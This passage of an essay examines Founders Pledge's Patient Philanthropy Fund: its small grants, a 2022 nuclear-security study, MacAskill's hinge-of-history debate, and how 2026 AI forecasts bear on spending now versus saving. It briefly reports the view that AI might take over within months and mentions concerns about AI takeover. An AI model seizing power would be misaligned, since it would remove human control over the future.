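| 2025 | METR | Measuring what AI systems can do on their own | $5,393 |

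These grants total $11,993, less than 0.4% of the fund's balance in November 2026. By then, the fund's page listed no grant for 2026, although the three previous grants were all made in August or September.

Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* gives several reasons for making grants this small. Small grants give the committee practice and a record, can add to what is known about patient giving, and let donors see how the committee makes decisions. They may also encourage other people to give.

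The fund's grants are unlikely to change much for the recipients. In the same year that the fund gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $2,600, the Founders Pledge group gave it £1.46 million, about seven hundred times as much. The grants are also limited as practice, because a committee that chooses one well-known organisation a year, with months to decide, gets little experience of putting millions of dollars into a crisis within days.

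Founders Pledge now presents the lack of activity as a success, writing of 2025 that "a quiet year is exactly what safeguarding the long-term future looks like". That is true if the fund looked hard and found nothing good enough, but the year would have been just as quiet if it had missed a good opportunity. Donors can't tell which happened unless the committee explains which large grants it considered and why it turned them down.

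### The nuclear grant

The 2022 grant is the best test of the fund so far, because the committee used it to examine a situation the fund was designed for. In 2021, the MacArthur Foundation had announced that it would leave nuclear security after a final three-year, $30 million programme. The committee asked researchers at Founders Pledge whether this had created opportunities for the fund.

The researchers interviewed several experts, including current and former grantmakers at large foundations. They concluded that giving $1,500 to $2,000 to an organisation working directly on nuclear risk would be mostly symbolic. They roughly estimated the coming funding shortfall at more than $7 million, even after counting new money from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. So they proposed to spend the $2,000 on studying the shortfall's effects. If the shortfall endangered no important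 work, other funders could use their millions elsewhere.

The researchers suggested Alexandra Toma, who headed the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network with the best database of grants in the field. They told the committee that her analysis might well have no effect but had a small chance of improving much larger decisions. The committee consulted one more expert and agreed. It had asked for 1,500 to 2,000 words and received more than 4,500.

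Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, found a smaller gap than the researchers had. MacArthur had given about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, and Longview expected to give about $10 million a year. MacArthur's final programme would pay out about $10 million a year until 2023, so its exit would have little effect on the field before then. After that, the field would be short of about $5 million a year if no other funder entered or left.

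By Toma's count, private donors gave about $47 million a year in total, and MacArthur gave about a third of that. Its withdrawal therefore removed a smaller share of the field's philanthropic funding than the rough half Trammell had mentioned. With Longview's money, the expected fall was about a tenth.

Toma nevertheless thought that the field urgently needed money. She expected experts to leave, perhaps for good, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine and growing arsenals in China and North Korea were increasing the danger. She thought that only replacing MacArthur's grants would not be enough, because the field had been short of money all along. She called it a "pivotal moment" and argued that commitments made over the next three years would shape the field for decades. She also thought that some organisations had survived for years on the loyalty of a single funder and might do better to merge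 or close. Toma ran a network of funders and invited new ones to join, so she had an interest in attracting money to the field. Her argument is harder to dismiss as fundraising, though, because she was willing to see some of the field's organisations close.

The fund says it is waiting for a pivotal moment, yet it made no further grant to the field. Founders Pledge wrote that the committee had no strong view on whether donors concerned with the long-term future should step in. The fund couldn't have done much anyway, because it had only about $2 million, enough to cover the gap for less than five months. Its November 2026 balance would have covered about eight months.

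A good database had made it fairly easy for Founders Pledge to estimate the shortfall, and the charity wanted similar databases for AI safety and biosecurity. In hindsight, it might have paid for a more quantitative analysis, with forecasts of whether another funder would arrive. It posted some such questions on public forecasting sites, including whether a new funder would commit at least $5 million a year by the end of 2023.

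Founders Pledge also noticed that whoever replaces a departing funder gains unusual power over a field, because grantees in need of money will agree to change. It saw this mostly as an opportunity. For example, if biosecurity funding collapsed, a new donor could require grantees to check whether publishing their findings would be dangerous. But the same power would let a committee of five impose its mistakes on a whole field, with few other funders left to disagree.

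Founders Pledge later returned to nuclear risk without using the patient fund. In 2025, it joined Longview in founding the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), which covers a separate fund that spends its money now. They wanted to address the problem that most promising projects need more money than any single funder can provide.

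## Does rapid AI progress mean the money should be spent now?

A fund that may wait for centuries makes sense only if the best time to spend is probably still to come. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt that when he wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He expected humanity's most dangerous and decisive period to fall within the next few centuries. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill examined the claim because it affects whether people who want to do good should give now or invest.

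### The hinge of history

MacAskill calls a time influential if a donor can expect to do a lot of good by spending a given sum at that time rather than investing it. He describes two views under which the present might be the most influential time.

One argument for spending now is that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for the stage at which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not how to keep itself safe. The argument holds only if the danger is temporary and people can reduce it. If the danger is permanent, humanity probably has no long future to protect. If it will be worse in two hundred years, the money may do more good then.

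The other view concerns value lock-in. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, thought that whoever controls the first AI that far exceeds human ability could decide which values govern civilisation from then on.

In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) wrote that many longtermists he knew would give the hinge claim a chance of more than 30%, which he thought was far too high. If a hundred trillion people are still to live, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million before looking at any evidence. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By comparison, a just-significant result from a good randomised trial is about three times as likely if the hypothesis being tested is true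 as if it is false.

His second argument is that a well-educated European in 1600 believed witches could summon storms and had never heard of most existential risks, so we would want such a person to pass their money on to us. Knowledge has kept growing since then, so our successors will probably spend better than we do.

MacAskill considered fast growth the best argument against his view. If the economy grew at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would be 10<sup>19</sup> times its present size for every atom in the galaxy, so growth has to slow down. Humanity is therefore living in an unusual period, when it is more likely to come across a decisive technology. But he replied that this does not make the present decades stand out from the next few centuries.

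The base-rate argument is less useful to a donor than it looks, because a donor only has to compare the present with other times when their money could be spent. MacAskill accepted this and argued that we are also unlikely to be the most influential people of the next thousand years. But in 2020 he was weighing informal arguments about AI, and there is now much more evidence to weigh against a low starting probability. He later told 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, that he had "really changed" his view and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

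### Alex and Bo

In 2022 Founders Pledge opened the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which makes grants continuously instead of saving its money. It funds work on great-power conflict and on risks from military and civilian technology. One AI project Founders Pledge had in mind was an agreement between states on incidents involving autonomous weapons, which might ease military rivalries now and serve as a basis for later AI governance.

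Founders Pledge's *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* explains how a donor might choose between the two. High expected investment returns favour the patient fund, as does the belief that some future crisis will need hundreds of millions of dollars at once. Near-term threats that people can reduce today favour the new catastrophic risks fund, as does a strong preference for helping people alive now. Donors who think the time of perils is now and will be short should prefer the new fund, while those who expect it later should prefer the patient fund. If such periods keep recurring, it may be best to support both.

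Two fictional start-up founders illustrate the choice. Alex expects transformative AI soon, built with roughly today's methods and more computing power, and thinks current safety research and diplomacy will help. Alex gives 80% to the new fund and 20% to the patient one. Bo expects powerful AI to differ fundamentally from current systems, perhaps in its hardware too, so today's safety work may be of little use. Bo also thinks progress could come as a surprise and leave little time for work that needs enormous sums. Bo gives 80% to the patient fund and the other 20% to the new one because avoiding a war between the United States and China matters now.

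Founders Pledge admitted that splitting a gift between the funds does not maximise expected good. If one fund does even 2% more good per dollar, it should in theory get everything. Founders Pledge defended splitting on the grounds that nobody can estimate the difference that precisely. One commenter on its forum post had feared that patient donors would neglect the people and institutions needed to spend money well in an emergency, and thought that running both funds solved this problem. Running both solves it only if enough donors choose the fund that spends now.

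### The forecasts of November 2026

METR, which received the patient fund's 2025 grant, measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

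Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined how much AI was speeding up research inside one leading company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

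The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded by moving its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at under 4%.

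*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and many people remained sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, one of the sceptics, Naam (2026), compared projections from METR's chart with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

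That is a large gap, but at one doubling every four months it amounts to a delay of only 20 or 21 months. The delay would be much longer only if real-world task lengths also grew more slowly, and Naam argues that they do. METR's own trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the estimates of human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

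This evidence supports Alex's belief that transformative AI is near. It also makes Bo's belief that it will come from different methods and hardware look less likely, since the progress has come from current kinds of systems. But Alex's plan also requires today's safety research to work, which this evidence doesn't show. Bo was right that progress could surprise people, including professional forecasters. But if very little time is left, Bo's reserve must already be large and ready to spend within months.

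### What waiting costs

MacAskill's measure of influence does not include the yearly risk that extinction or lock-in ends the chance to help. He counted that risk as part of the discount rate in Trammell's model. A donor can therefore accept his whole argument about the hinge of history and still have reason to spend soon.

Suppose that money earns 7% a year and that each year brings a 20% chance of permanently losing the opportunity to do good with it. After three years, a dollar has grown to about $1.23, but there is only a 51% chance that it can still do any good. Its expected value is about $0.63, so later grants must do 1.6 times as much good per dollar as grants made now for waiting to break even. If the yearly chance is 5%, the expected value is about $1.05 and waiting is slightly better. Growth and risk balance when the yearly chance is about 6.5%.

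| Yearly chance of losing the opportunity | Expected value of $1 after 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.05 | $1.18 |
| 10% | $0.89 | $0.69 |
| 20% | $0.63 | $0.21 |
| 40% | $0.26 | $0.01 |

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies a yearly chance of roughly 30–60% that AI will start to outperform top experts. Even if this made money useless only one time in five, the yearly chance of loss would be about 6–12%, which is around or above the break-even point.

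The same risk weakens Trammell's argument for letting impatient funders go first. In the earlier example, two funders discounted the future at 0.5% and 4% a year. A shared 20% annual risk raises these rates to 20.5% and 24%. If each has $100 million, the patient funder should start spending about $17 million a year immediately instead of waiting fifty years. If the patient funder has only $1 million, it should still wait, but for about twelve years instead of 160, and the opportunity has only a 7% chance of lasting that long.

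Better knowledge could still justify waiting. Some of Hoeijmakers's experts thought a tenfold gain in ten years was possible. At a steady pace, that means a twofold gain in three years, more than the 1.6-fold gain needed. But that was their optimistic case, and the estimate leaves out other donors, who might take the best opportunities first.

### Saving for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill still thinks large donors should save, but now for years instead of centuries. He and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss this in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI. They argue that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid growth in AI capabilities. They think investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the original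 sum by then. Donors could also buy AI labour, so new projects would no longer have to spend years hiring.

Whether to spend now depends on what a donor wants to achieve. Money that arrives too late to prevent extinction doesn't help a donor who mainly fears extinction. But Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) considers problems beyond an AI takeover, and how donors might spend money after superintelligence arrives. A reserve keeps some of its value if humanity survives and its future could still turn out much better or worse.

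*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published by Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform, argues for spending sooner. In a draft, MacAskill had estimated that a large donor might want to give about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30–50% is closer. It argues that new organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and that donors need practice, which they can't get by suddenly giving away a fortune. Manifund also wants people to spend while humans still hold power, and is uneasy about a plan to give AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars and ask them to solve alignment.

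MacAskill concedes part of this, and worries that his argument fails if good philanthropy depends on slow, real-world learning that AI labour can't speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also discusses opportunities that close before anyone can leave the problem to a superintelligent assistant. For now, AI labour is weakest at the work where grantmakers most need help. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful.

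MacAskill and Davidson also say the case for saving is much weaker for small donors. According to Manifund, MacAskill thinks there are already enough worthwhile opportunities to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The patient fund is only a small fraction of that, so it could spend everything now without running out of good projects, provided other donors have left some unfunded.

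### AI shares and AI donors

The patient fund owns a global index fund, so it would get only part of the gains from an AI boom. As a hypothetical example, if AI companies made up a fifth of the index and rose tenfold while the rest of the index stayed flat, the fund would grow to 2.8 times its size. Donors who held only AI shares would have ten times as much as before, and the fund would hold a smaller part of the field's money.

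AI shares could also fall while AI improves, if investors came to doubt that spending on it would be profitable. An AI emergency might then happen when the shares meant to pay for the response had lost value.

A bigger problem for the patient fund may be that other donors are about to become much richer. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes MacAskill calling the company's stock market flotation "a huge unlock of charitable money", due to arrive in stages over the next year. nescio13, a critic of longtermism, wondered whether that would be like winning a hand of whist on the Titanic.

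In Manifund's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of all the money in the field. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, but others are by then giving $1 trillion a year, the donor supplies only about 1%. Trammell's case for patience assumed that other funders were spending too fast. But much of the money for AI safety is now in shares that its owners have not yet sold, so funding is scarce today and may be plentiful in a few years.

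But pledged money has not yet been granted, and it would shrink if share prices fell. People whose wealth comes from an AI company may also be reluctant to pay for work that threatens the company. A fund with independent money could fill such a gap, much as Trammell hoped the Patient Philanthropy Fund would when a major funder left a field.

### When would the fund act?

The researcher Tristan Cook has helped model a middle course, in which funders spend on AI safety now but keep a reserve for a "fire alarm", a sign that advanced AI is close. Safety research could be worth more after the alarm than before it. Trammell found a subtle problem in this part of the model, and Cook had not recalculated the results. Cook guessed that money would most likely be of little use after the alarm, and that donors should give faster.

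The alarm may also be hard to recognise. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A committee that waits for an unmistakable signal might not get one in time.

Founders Pledge says only that the fund will make a large grant when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises". Neither Founders Pledge nor the committee appears to have published a level of AI capability, a forecast or a funding shortfall that would trigger one, so donors can't tell whether the news of November 2026 brought a large AI grant any closer. Before the fund existed, Trammell discussed the danger that humanity might destroy itself before a patient donor spends anything (80,000 Hours, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*).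 He does not appear to have published anything in 2025 or 2026 on how short AI timelines change his conclusions.
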